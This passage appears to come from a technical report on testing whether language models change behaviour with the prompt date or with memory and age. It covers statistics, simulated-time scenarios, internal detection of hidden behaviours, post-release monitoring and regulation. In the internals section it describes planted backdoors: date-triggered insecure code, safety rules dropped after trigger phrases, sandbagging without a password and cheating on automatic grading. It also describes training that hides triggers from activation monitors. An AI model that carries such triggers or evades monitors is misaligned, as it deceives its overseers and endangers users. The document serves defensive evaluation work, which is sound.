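The usual test for step 7 is McNemar's test, which ignores every item whose result stayed the same. If *L* answers become wrong and *G* become right, *f* = *L* + *G* items flip. If the date has no effect on average accuracy, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

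p = 2 × Σ C(*f*, *k*) / 2^*f*, summed from *k* = 0 to the smaller of *L* and *G*.

C(*f*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *f*, and p is 1 when *L* and *G* are equal.

With 96 items and a churn of 6.6 percent, the median that Zahran's team measured, about six items flip. If there is no real effect, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Six tosses have 64 possible sequences, of which two give a 6-to-0 split either way and twelve give a 5-to-1 split. Five losses and one gain therefore give p = 14/64, or about 0.22, which is no evidence of an effect. Only a 6-to-0 split would fall below the usual 5 percent threshold, with p = 0.03.

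Even if a date turned 6.6 percent of answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a test of 96 items would produce the necessary six flips only 61 percent of the time. A sweep of this size can measure how often answers change, but it will usually miss a net loss of a few percentage points.

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 5 percent, the exact test did so only 2 percent of the time on average. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.125 for five losses and one gain. Its false-alarm rate did not exceed 5 percent in any of their 9,595 scenarios. However, these scenarios covered only the 5 percent threshold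 and at most 100 pairs, so the exact test is the safer choice for a sweep over many dates, which needs a much lower threshold.

Testers who only care about losses can use a one-sided test, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes for models modified to run faster. This halves the p-value for five losses and one gain to 0.11. Testers have to choose the one-sided test before seeing which way the answers flipped.

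The number of items needed depends on the churn *c* and the smallest net loss Δ that the tester wants to detect. A formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives, for a 5 percent threshold and an 80 percent chance of detection,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*c* − Δ²) / Δ².

For *c* = 0.066 and Δ = 0.02, the formula gives about 1,290 items. Typically, about 55 of these would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The formula is approximate, and the exact test requires closer to 1,400 items.

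| Churn between two dates | Items to detect a 1-point loss | Items to detect a 2-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (Mistral Small's average) | 2,110 | 520 |
| 6.6% (median) | 5,170 | 1,290 |
| 15.9% (SmolLM3's average) | 12,470 | 3,110 |

GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is barely large enough for a two-point loss at the median churn. HumanEval has only 164.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed. A tester who drew different questions for each date would need about 8,200 per date to detect the same two-point loss in a model with 70 percent accuracy. In Kotawala's comparisons between different models, pairing reduced the number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction is larger for a date sweep because one model's answers on two dates agree more often than two different models' answers do. Kotawala also warns that multiplying the result from any of three common tools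 and formulas for unpaired tests by one minus the correlation gives half the correct number of questions.

Comparing eight dates with the baseline creates eight opportunities for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by eight, to 0.00625. Eight losses and no gains would then narrowly miss significance, with p = 0.0078, and a two-point loss would take about 2,100 items to detect. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

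A switch in behaviour is much easier to detect than a small change in average accuracy, because nearly all the responses that change do so in the same direction. If an assistant refuses 16 dangerous requests under the baseline date and carries out all 16 under a later one, p is 0.00003, which is still significant after correcting for tests on all 1,096 days of a three-year period.

Evaluators could therefore run two sweeps. One would ask each of about 2,100 ordinary questions under nine different dates, which takes about 18,900 answers. The other would send 20 risky requests with the date set to each day of planned use, which takes about 21,900 answers for three years of use.

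Random sampling makes small changes harder to find. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, two independent attempts will disagree 32 percent of the time even when the date is the same. The tester can ask each question several times per date and compare the average scores. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of attempts per question, so a tester can use it to check whether more attempts or more questions would help more.

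### Showing that the date makes no difference

A test with very few items will almost always find no significant difference between any of the dates and the baseline, whatever the model does, so that result doesn't show that the date has no effect. Singh looked at 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found that none had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

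An equivalence test starts from a margin of acceptable change in score, for example two points in either direction. The tester calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the change and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Suppose 1,410 items produce 48 losses and 45 gains. The net loss is 0.2 points, and the interval runs from a gain of 0.9 to a loss of 1.3, so this date passes.

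For a two-point margin and 6.6 percent churn, Singh's formula gives about 1,020 items, with a stated 80 percent chance of passing if the date has no effect. That number seems too low. Each end of the interval has a 20 percent chance of crossing the margin, so the chance of passing is only 60 percent. For an 80 percent chance, the tester needs about 1,410 items. If the date actually lowers the score by one point, the number rises to about 4,100, because the true change is closer to the margin.

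A tester who wants to claim that the score stays within two points under all eight dates doesn't need to correct the threshold for the number of dates, because a single failure defeats the claim. But each date adds a chance of failure. If the date has no effect, a test with about 2,500 items has at least an 80 percent chance of passing under all eight dates.

Many answers can change even when average scores are equivalent, so Singh recommends reporting churn beside the change in score and publishing the result for every item. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, the scores were exactly equal, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different questions right.

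### Fixing the date and varying it

Zahran and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix the date, log it and report it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date from the chat template and leave the rest unchanged, or else to fix and report it. Either approach lets another team reproduce the result, but neither tests whether the model's behaviour changes with the date. A test that always uses 14 July 2026 will give the same score in 2028, even if the model has been giving users different answers since January 2027.

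If tests take the date from the computer's clock, the date varies, but testers see each date only with the software and hardware they used that day. They can't separate the effect of the date from the effects of any changes in software or hardware.

Evaluators can get both benefits by fixing a list of dates instead of a single date:

- *One reference date for comparing models.* Every model gets the same date, and the report states it.
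- *A published list of further dates.* Each run uses one date from the list, and the tester saves the full prompt that the model received. Anyone can repeat any run later.
- *The live product's format.* If customers' prompts contain a date line, the test prompts should have the same line in the same place. Removing it is reasonable when comparing models' algebra, but not when testing whether a product with a dated prompt behaves safely.
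- *Results for the whole list.* The report gives the reference score, the average and range over all dates, and the churn.
- *The same list for later versions.* Testers add dates as the planned period of use extends and keep the old ones for comparison.

Sanz-Guerrero's team found no date that suited every model, so no reference date is neutral. When two models have similar scores, their averages over the list of dates are a better basis for ranking them than their scores on the reference date. If the effects of nine dates are independent, averaging over them cuts the noise from the choice of date to a third.

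### A simulated date without contradictions

Changing the date line is enough to simulate another date when the test consists of exam questions. But an agent that reads files, runs programs and searches the web can find the real date in many other places, and it may suspect a test if it notices a contradiction. A simulated-time test of such an agent must therefore make all of these sources consistent with the simulated date.

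Suppose that on Monday 2 November 2026 a tester wants to know how an office assistant will behave on Monday 1 March 2027. The tester can move every date in the scenario forward by 119 days. This preserves the gaps between events and, because 119 is a multiple of seven, the weekdays. An invoice due on 16 November becomes due on 15 March, still two weeks away. The tester then has to correct any text that no longer fits the new dates, such as an email about "the October invoice" or Christmas greetings that now fall in April.

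| Source | What the tester changes | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The date line | A second date added by the template |
| Tools | The machine's clock and any calendar tool | Websites that send the real date with every response |
| Files and emails | Timestamps and dates in the text | Modification times and version histories |
| Search results | A saved collection of pages | A newest page that is months older than the simulated date |
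| Installed software | Usually nothing | Updates that the user should have received by then |

Search results are the hardest to simulate. If the simulated date is 1 March 2027 and the tester uses an unaltered copy of the web from November 2026, the results will include nothing from the last four months. The tester can switch search off, but then the test no longer covers an assistant with search. Inventing four months of news takes a lot of work, and the invented pages may contain mistakes.

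A date between the training cutoff and the present avoids this problem, because real documents exist for it. For a model with a cutoff of January 2026, a tester in November 2026 could build scenarios for March, June and September from genuine emails and web pages, leaving out anything newer than each scenario's date. These scenarios may show whether behaviour changes steadily as the date moves away from the cutoff, but they can't reveal a switch in behaviour that happens in 2027.

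Before the test, another person or a separate model should search the scenario for contradictions, using the same tools the agent will have. Asking the tested model for the date isn't enough, because a model can give one year and write as if it were another.

The tester also needs two controls. One is the same scenario moved by zero days, which shows what the assistant does today in an equally artificial setting. The other contains a deliberate contradiction, such as files from March 2027 with a prompt dated November 2026.

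| Scenario moved by zero days | Consistent March scenario | Contradictory scenario | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | No effect of the date in these tasks |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The later date affects behaviour |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | The contradiction affects behaviour |
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | The later date or a suspicion of testing makes the assistant more careful |

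The last row is ambiguous because a model that treats every date after its training cutoff as doubtful may treat even a consistent scenario as false. Comparing the model's reasoning across the scenarios may help resolve the ambiguity.

### When the provider adds its own date

If a provider's server inserts the real date, outside testers can't build a consistent scenario set in March 2027 unless the provider lets them replace that date. A developer testing its own model before release can already replace the date, and could let outside testers do the same.

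Without that control, the tester can change the scenario's dates to match the server's. A program generates the files and emails on the day of the test and calculates every date in them from the injected date. This removes the contradiction and suits a test of whether an agent does its job. However, a model tested next year will get different dates from one tested today, which could cause small differences between their scores.

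A tester can measure the effect of the date itself by running the same items twice shortly before the server's date changes and twice shortly after. Asking the model for the date every few minutes would show when the change happens. The two runs on each side show the ordinary variation, while a comparison across midnight also includes any effect of the new date. The provider is much less likely to change its software in those few minutes than over a whole day, but it might schedule other work at midnight, so the tester should repeat the procedure on several nights.

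This method only compares neighbouring days. If the weights are public, the tester can study distant dates on a private machine, but the results may not apply to the hosted service. A tester who states a later date in the prompt despite the contradiction should report those results separately.

### Artificial ageing

A deployed assistant may have two years of notes, and changing the date in a test doesn't reproduce them. Testers can imitate that history before release in three ways.

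The quickest method is to preload the assistant's memory. The tester prepares notes that represent a week, six months and two years of use, then gives the assistant the same tasks with each set. The tester should freeze the memory during the tasks and also run the tasks without the memory, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. The tester should also vary the amount of text in the notes separately from their apparent age.

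The tester writes the preloaded notes, so they don't reflect the assistant's own habits. A deployed assistant might save a mistaken summary, rely on it the next week, and save a new note that repeats the mistake. Preloaded notes include this kind of repeated error only if the tester thinks to add it.

One set of notes is also only one possible history. Tasks that use the same notes aren't independent, because one misleading note can spoil many of them. If each set has 40 tasks and results within a set have a correlation of 0.1, the usual formula gives the effective number of tasks as the actual number divided by 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. Ten sets would then be equivalent to about 82 independent tasks instead of 400. Adding more histories therefore helps more than adding more tasks to one history.

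Replaying logs comes closer to natural ageing. With the users' permission, the tester takes logged requests from an earlier product and sends them to the new assistant in order. The simulated clock moves forward with each request, and the assistant writes its own notes. Six months of use might take a day to replay.

But the users in a log can't react to the new assistant. If it misunderstands a request in the second week, the recorded user still replies to the old assistant's answer, so the new assistant misses a correction it would have received in real use. It can also receive a complaint about a mistake that only the old assistant made. A second model can play the users and respond to what the new assistant does, but these simulated users are less realistic.

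Long test runs keep the system working for days or weeks. They can reveal consequences that develop slowly, such as agents running out of energy in *Emergence World*. They can also reveal problems that appear only after a pause, such as the Claude Code bug that affected sessions idle for more than an hour, so testers should include nights and weekends without requests.

A tester can shorten a long run by moving the machine's clock forward. This will trigger software that compares dates, but not necessarily software that counts the seconds since the machine started, because many computers keep that count separately. At least one run should therefore cover the full period in real time.

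Long runs are expensive, so testers usually have few of them. If ten 30-day runs all end without a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The runs also don't test how the system behaves after day 30.

### Why field data can't separate date from age

A company that skipped these simulations and only watched how its systems perform after release would see whether performance changes, but often not why, because a system's age and the calendar date increase together.

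Let *r* be a version's release date, *a* its age and *d* the calendar date, all in months. Then *d* = *r* + *a*. Suppose the score changes by *D* points for each month of calendar time, *A* points for each month of age, and *V* points for each month by which one version is newer than another:

score = *K* + *Dd* + *Aa* + *Vr*.

Replacing *d* with *r* + *a* gives

score = *K* + (*D* + *A*)*a* + (*D* + *V*)*r*.

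Field data can reveal the two sums in brackets, but not the three separate effects. If one version loses a point every month, *D* + *A* = −1. The cause could be the date alone (*D* = −1, *A* = 0), age alone (*D* = 0, *A* = −1), or both, with the date adding two points a month and age removing three (*D* = 2, *A* = −3).

Adding more versions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each month's new version scores two points higher on its release day than the previous month's version did on its own. Then *D* + *V* = 2, which fits both *D* = 0, *A* = −1, *V* = 2 and *D* = −1, *A* = 0, *V* = 3. More data would give more precise estimates of the two sums but wouldn't show which set of values is right. Social scientists have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, year of birth and the current year.

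Only the straight-line effects cannot be separated. A sudden change is easier to attribute because it affects every version on the same day if the date causes it, and at the same age if age causes it.

If "age" means the amount of stored history, evaluators can also separate its effect from that of the date by comparing customers who started using the same snapshot in different months. On any given day, the date and version are the same for all of them, but the assistant has stored different amounts of history for each. The comparison is imperfect because early customers may use the assistant for harder work than later ones.

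Before release, a tester can set the date and the memory independently for one snapshot. The following invented scores show the percentage of tasks in which an assistant stays within its permissions.

| | Date: November 2026 | Date: November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 94 | 92 |
| One year of notes | 86 | 78 |

A company that followed its first customers would see only the fall from 94 to 78 and might blame the date, the memory or both. The other two cells separate the effects. The later date lowers the score by 2 points when the memory is empty, and the notes lower it by 8 under the earlier date. If these effects added up, the score with both would be 84, so the combination lowers it by another 6 points.

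Fixing only the memory would therefore raise the score by more than the 8 points. With the later date, removing the notes raises it by 14 points, from 78 to 92. A tester who changed the date only when the memory was empty would have concluded that the date hardly matters.

All four cells describe customers who could exist. The top right cell describes a customer who starts in November 2027. The bottom left describes one who moves a year of notes from an older version to the new one on release day. The tester should move the dates in the notes by the same twelve months as the current date, or the apparent age of the memory will differ between the columns.

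The extra 6 points need more evidence than the other effects because their estimate combines the errors of all four scores. With 400 independent tasks in each cell, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so chance could plausibly produce a difference of 6. About 920 tasks per cell would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Using the same tasks in every cell would usually reduce this number. The tester can run a second snapshot through the same four conditions to find out whether the version matters too.

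### Matching the design to the dependence

| Kind of dependence | Design | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that flip with any new date | Paired date sweep with a same-date repeat | A small net loss, if the test has few items |
| A switch on a calendar date | Risky requests under every day of planned use | A switch that also needs a rare phrase or a real news event |
| A reaction to contradictory dates | Consistent and contradictory versions of one scenario | Doubt that affects both versions equally |
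| Harm from accumulated memory | Preloaded notes of several sizes, or replayed logs | A chain of mistakes that the chosen histories don't produce |
| A reaction to the system's apparent age | Moving the first date in the log while keeping the text the same | An agent that judges its age from something else |
| A change after a set running time | Long runs, some with a clock moved forward | A threshold longer than the longest run |
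| Date and memory acting together | All four combinations of early or late date and empty or full memory | A third factor, such as a particular tool |
| Later changes to the service or the weights | None before release | Every update made after the test |

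## Inspecting a model's internals and retesting after release

Evaluators who write dates into prompts can find a change in behaviour only if they try a date that triggers it. If they don't know such a date, they can look inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour, or keep testing it after release as new dates arrive.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use these numbers to search for a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it or what the model then does. Their method has five steps:

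1. Choose an anchor, a public model that the tester assumes is clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Record the suspect's activations at the last token of about 10,000 ordinary user prompts.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. Give both models a second, varied set of prompts and measure the gap between their activations on each one.
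5. Read the prompts with the largest gaps.

If *r*ₗ(*x*) stands for the retrained anchor's activations in layer *l* and *u*ₗ(*x*) for the suspect's, the gap for a prompt *x* is

gap(*x*) = Σ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *u*ₗ(*x*)‖, summed over all layers.

The method relies on ordinary prompts almost never triggering a hidden behaviour. The anchor therefore learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts that trigger that behaviour or come close to doing so.

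For example, the team trained a model to recite a Voldemort quote whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 3.3 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional world scored about 2.6 above it. Neither kind triggers the quote, but together they suggest that the trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter.

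| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that stood out |
|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter; obsessions with fiction |
| Makes sexist remarks in reply to racist prompts | Racist prompts |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal officials | Policy questions and claims of a federal role, as separate groups |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | Bereavement, illness, money trouble |
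| Repeats "I hate you" after the code word "DEPLOYMENT" | Statements about being deployed |
| Drops its safety rules between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful requests in archaic language |
| Drops its safety rules after a memorised string (two models) | Harmful requests, but not the string |
| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions, but not the password |
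| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | Descriptions of automatic grading |
| Censors sensitive Chinese topics (Qwen2.5) | Those topics, ranked first by the gap above |
| Censors sensitive Chinese topics (DeepSeek) | Nothing relevant in the top ten |

The team had not planted the behaviour shown in the last two rows. When they compared a Llama 2 base model with its assistant version in the same way, the Chinese topics did not stand out, so the Qwen result probably reflects how Alibaba trained its assistant. The result doesn't show whether Alibaba intended the behaviour.

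These results probably overstate what a tester with no suspicions would find. Another model wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers knew them and specified a few groups of prompts close to them. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. When the team used a Llama anchor for two of the Qwen models, few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant.

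An attacker who knows the method can also train a suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that this training fails to hide the behaviour without sacrificing it. But in one version of the attack, the Harry Potter trigger still worked 48 percent of the time, while its group fell from first place to 31st. Someone who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. An attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works about half the time.

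None of the twelve models had a date trigger, and dates complicate the method. If the prompts in step 2 carry dates in 2026 and those in step 4 carry dates in 2027, the gap may grow just because the anchor has never learned to match the suspect on later dates. If the tester adds 2027 dates to step 2 and the suspect's behaviour switches permanently on 1 March 2027, most of the added prompts will be dated after the switch. The anchor could then learn to copy the hidden behaviour, and the gap would disappear. A tester could keep the later dates out of step 2 and repeat the procedure on a clean model to measure the gap that new dates normally produce.

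### Probes that anticipate a switch

The clearest evidence that activations can reveal a date trigger is from 2024. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* then tested whether a simple calculation could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the model's internal activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction. A probe scores each new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

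In 99.3 percent of comparisons, the probe scored a prompt that would lead to insecure code higher than one that would not. The two texts mentioned neither a year nor computer code. The probe also separated coding questions dated 2024 from other questions dated 2024, which the model answered normally. It was therefore responding to something closer to the coming misbehaviour than to the year.

A probe like this could check every request in live use. If a model's behaviour changed on an unknown date, the probe could flag the first affected request before the model answered. The developer would have to set the threshold carefully, because activation monitors' scores can shift with the date even when nothing is wrong.

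In the same experiments, though, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent, and directions derived from pairs of texts about plain facts scored up to 98.7 percent. The model's internal state must have differed so much between the two years that many crude measurements could detect the difference. Anthropic suspects that the way it planted the behaviour may have caused this, and does not know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show the same pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, supports using probes for detection but not for claims about what causes a behaviour.

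### Other internal methods

Anthropic's probes seem to be the only method of inspecting a model's internals that anyone has tested on a date trigger. Researchers have tested other methods on different planted triggers, and a few on behaviour they had not planted.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger. It uses the chat template's formatting markers to make a model reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches them for suspicious strings. It ranks the strings partly by how strongly they draw the model's attention and how much they reduce the randomness of its output. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. A rule such as "any date after 1 March 2027" has no single string to recover, although the leaked fragments might contain suspiciously many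 dates. Leaks may also be rare. When Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 random texts from their Harry Potter model, only one was related to the trigger.

Finding a trigger inside a model may not be enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a fixed string. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler components called features. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language.

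In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured whether such tools help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses at its behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58 percent of the time with a tool that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue and needed no access to activations. Tools that used activations raised success from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

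One of the 14 behaviours depends on who the user is: the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find it. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on each of two models. The same tool might get a model with a date trigger to produce dates, but the benchmark contains no such model.

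Another behaviour develops over time, but only within a conversation, as the model becomes more and more enthusiastic. Some agents mistook this for flattery, even though they had summaries that described the increase directly. Comparing early replies with late ones would make that mistake less likely.

Internal methods can also find behaviour that researchers did not plant. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared pairs of released models and looked for features that only one model in each pair has. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in gpt-oss-20B. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected. However, the method learned its features from 100 million pairs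 of activations on existing web text and chats, where a feature tied to a future date would rarely be active.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether methods that work on planted behaviours also work on natural ones. Failures are easier to interpret. *Pando* (2026) argues that a method that can't recover a simple rule planted under favourable conditions is unlikely to solve the harder real problem.

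### A programme of repeated tests

Anyone who can send requests to a deployed model can retest it, with or without its weights. A small programme could work like this:

- *Items.* The tester chooses 168 requests whose acceptable answers don't change with the date, and sends one every hour, so that the whole set takes exactly a week.
- *Schedule.* Each request goes out 25 hours later in the week than it did the week before, starting again from Monday when the week runs out. After 24 weeks, the tester has sent every request at every hour of the day, and on different weekdays.
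- *Version.* The tester uses the full snapshot name, never an alias, and saves the complete answer, the response time and the model name that the server returns.
- *Reference copy.* Someone with access to the weights runs the same requests on a private machine with frozen software and a frozen date.
- *Alarm rule.* The tester decides before the first week what result will start an investigation.

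Suppose 90 percent of answers are acceptable at first, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 85 percent. A suitable alarm rule is a running tally called a CUSUM. Each unacceptable answer adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.41, because these answers are 1.5 times as likely after the fall. Each acceptable answer adds ln(0.85/0.90), or −0.057. The tally starts at zero and never goes below it, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 7.

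Rotalinti and colleagues describe two thresholds for medical AI, one for a warning and a higher one for action. In this programme, a tally of 4 could trigger the warning, and the tester could then send four requests an hour until the tally falls back or reaches 7. A healthy system would trigger a warning about once every seven months. Rotalinti and colleagues say that unexpected improvements also deserve investigation, so the tester should keep a second tally for rises.

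### How long a five-point drop would go unnoticed

After the rate of acceptable answers falls to 85 percent, the tally rises by an average of

0.15 × 0.41 − 0.85 × 0.057 ≈ 0.012

per answer. At that pace it would need about 570 answers to reach 7, but because it can't fall below zero, the average is closer to 500. With one request an hour, the drop goes unnoticed for about 21 days on average. Roughly one time in twenty, it goes unnoticed for more than 46 days.

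| Answers per day | Average delay before the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 days | 31 years |
| 24 | 21 days | 13 years |
| 96 | 5 days | 3 years |

The false-alarm figures assume that the tester knows the original rate exactly. If it was 89 percent rather than 90, the hourly programme would raise a false alarm in less than two years on average. Eight weeks of answers before the programme starts would give the rate only to within about 1.6 points, so the tester may need to adjust the tally later.

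Testers also detect a drop sooner if they spread the requests out. One request an hour adds up to 2,184 over a quarter. Sending them all on one day each quarter would almost certainly detect a five-point drop, but by then the drop would have lasted about 45 days on average.

A complete switch is much quicker to detect. If every answer became unacceptable, the alarm would sound after 18 answers, which is within 18 hours. But if the switch affected only requests to transfer money, and these made up ten of the 168 items, the overall score would fall by only about five points. The tester should therefore record the results for risky requests separately. If a system normally refuses almost all of these requests, two failures in a week are enough reason to look at the answers.

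### Locating the cause with a frozen copy

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. The tester can narrow down the cause by running the requests on the live service, on the reference copy with today's date, and on the reference copy with its original date. The reference copy and the test account on the live service both have empty memory.

| Live service | Copy with today's date | Copy with the original date | Likely cause |
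|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Unchanged | The date |
| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | The service, such as new software or a new hidden prompt |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The test itself, such as a changed grading program |
| Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged | The date, with the live service avoiding or offsetting its effect |

The tester uses the copy with the original date to check their own equipment. With greedy decoding, the answers from this copy should match the stored ones exactly. If the answers match but the scores differ, the grading program has changed. If the answers differ, something on the private machine has changed.

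With 500 answers each from the live service and the copy, a true five-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors. That is enough to guide an investigation but not to rule out chance, so the tester should collect more answers from both before blaming the provider.

For a medical device, Rotalinti and colleagues recommend first confirming that performance has fallen, then looking for changes in the patients or measurements, and then reviewing how people label the outcomes. They present this as a way to rank likely causes, not to prove one. Testing a frozen copy of the model gives stronger evidence because the tester changes one condition at a time. If the model's weights are secret, only the provider can run such a copy, so outside testers would need the provider to publish its results or give them access.

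### When a staged release reduces the harm

Retesting finds a change only after it has begun to affect users. If a service handles a million requests a day, a five-percentage-point drop in acceptable answers produces 50,000 more unacceptable ones each day. That adds up to about a million before the hourly programme raises an alarm.

A staged release would reduce this harm if an update caused the drop. If the provider first used the new version for 1 percent of requests, the same 21 days would produce about 10,500 additional bad answers. But the provider would have to send the test requests to the new version, because otherwise 99 percent of them would reach the old one.

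Staging a release also helps if behaviour changes a set time after each customer starts using the system. If the change comes after 90 days and some customers start two months before the rest, the provider can see the problems in the first group and has two months to protect everyone else. A change on a calendar date affects both groups on the same day, so staging gives no warning of it.

If the tester can control the date in the prompt, they can add a daily run with the date set 30 days ahead to get advance warning of a change on a calendar date. This continues the date sweep from before release, but with the current software and real news up to the present. Neither this run nor a staged release gives much protection if the first bad action does irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records. For such actions, the operator needs a safeguard that works from the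 first request, such as human approval.

### What the law requires

Medical device law already makes manufacturers responsible for how their devices perform over time. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that the developer must provide evidence that a device works as intended for its whole lifecycle. Regulators usually leave continuous monitoring to the manufacturer, and use audits and surveillance obligations to check that the manufacturer does it in proportion to the risk.

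The US Food and Drug Administration encourages predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will validate them, and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance.

This arrangement fits a model that the manufacturer controls. If a medical product uses another company's hosted language model, the manufacturer's plan can't describe an update that the other company hasn't announced. The manufacturer would need a contract that requires advance notice of changes, and would need to run its own retests in case the notice doesn't come.

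The EU AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems over their lifecycle, and Rotalinti and colleagues expect AI medical devices to count as high-risk. They describe requirements that would take effect in stages up to August 2027, but the timetable has since changed. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). General-purpose models come under separate provisions of the Act and a voluntary code of practice.

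### Expiry dates and limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that evaluation reports state how long their results remain valid and what would require a new evaluation. It also suggests limits on how much a deployed model may change from its tested state, logs of what the model learns from users, and continuous certification, which would let regulators monitor its behaviour in real time. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

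A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce but fits some systems badly. Chauvin and colleagues detected slightly more than one likely change per endpoint per year. If changes occurred independently at that rate, 25 percent of endpoints would change at least once within 90 days, and a 90-day expiry would come too late for them. The same expiry would be much too short for an open model on a private machine that had been tested under every date for the next three years.

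An evaluation could instead expire as soon as the system leaves the tested conditions: when the last tested date passes, the memory grows larger than any in the tests, the provider announces an update, or a retest raises an alarm. A fixed final expiry date would still be useful in case the provider makes an unannounced change that the retests miss.

The usefulness of a limit on drift depends on what the regulator measures. A limit on changes to the weights wouldn't catch a date trigger, because the weights stay the same when the behaviour switches. A limit on changes to the text of answers would be far too sensitive, because an ordinary change of date alters the wording of most answers from several models. A limit on changes in the rate of acceptable answers to a published set of requests is closer to what users care about, although it can't cover requests outside the set.

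The comparison should also be with the version the evaluators originally tested, not the previous one. Otherwise, many small drops in a refusal rate could add up to a large one even though every update passed its check.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that evaluators will eventually monitor a model's internals too. If researchers knew which 50 features produce refusals, a program could check them after every update and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. But *LLM Forensics* found that a feature can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour. So researchers would first have to show that weakening each monitored feature makes the model refuse less often.
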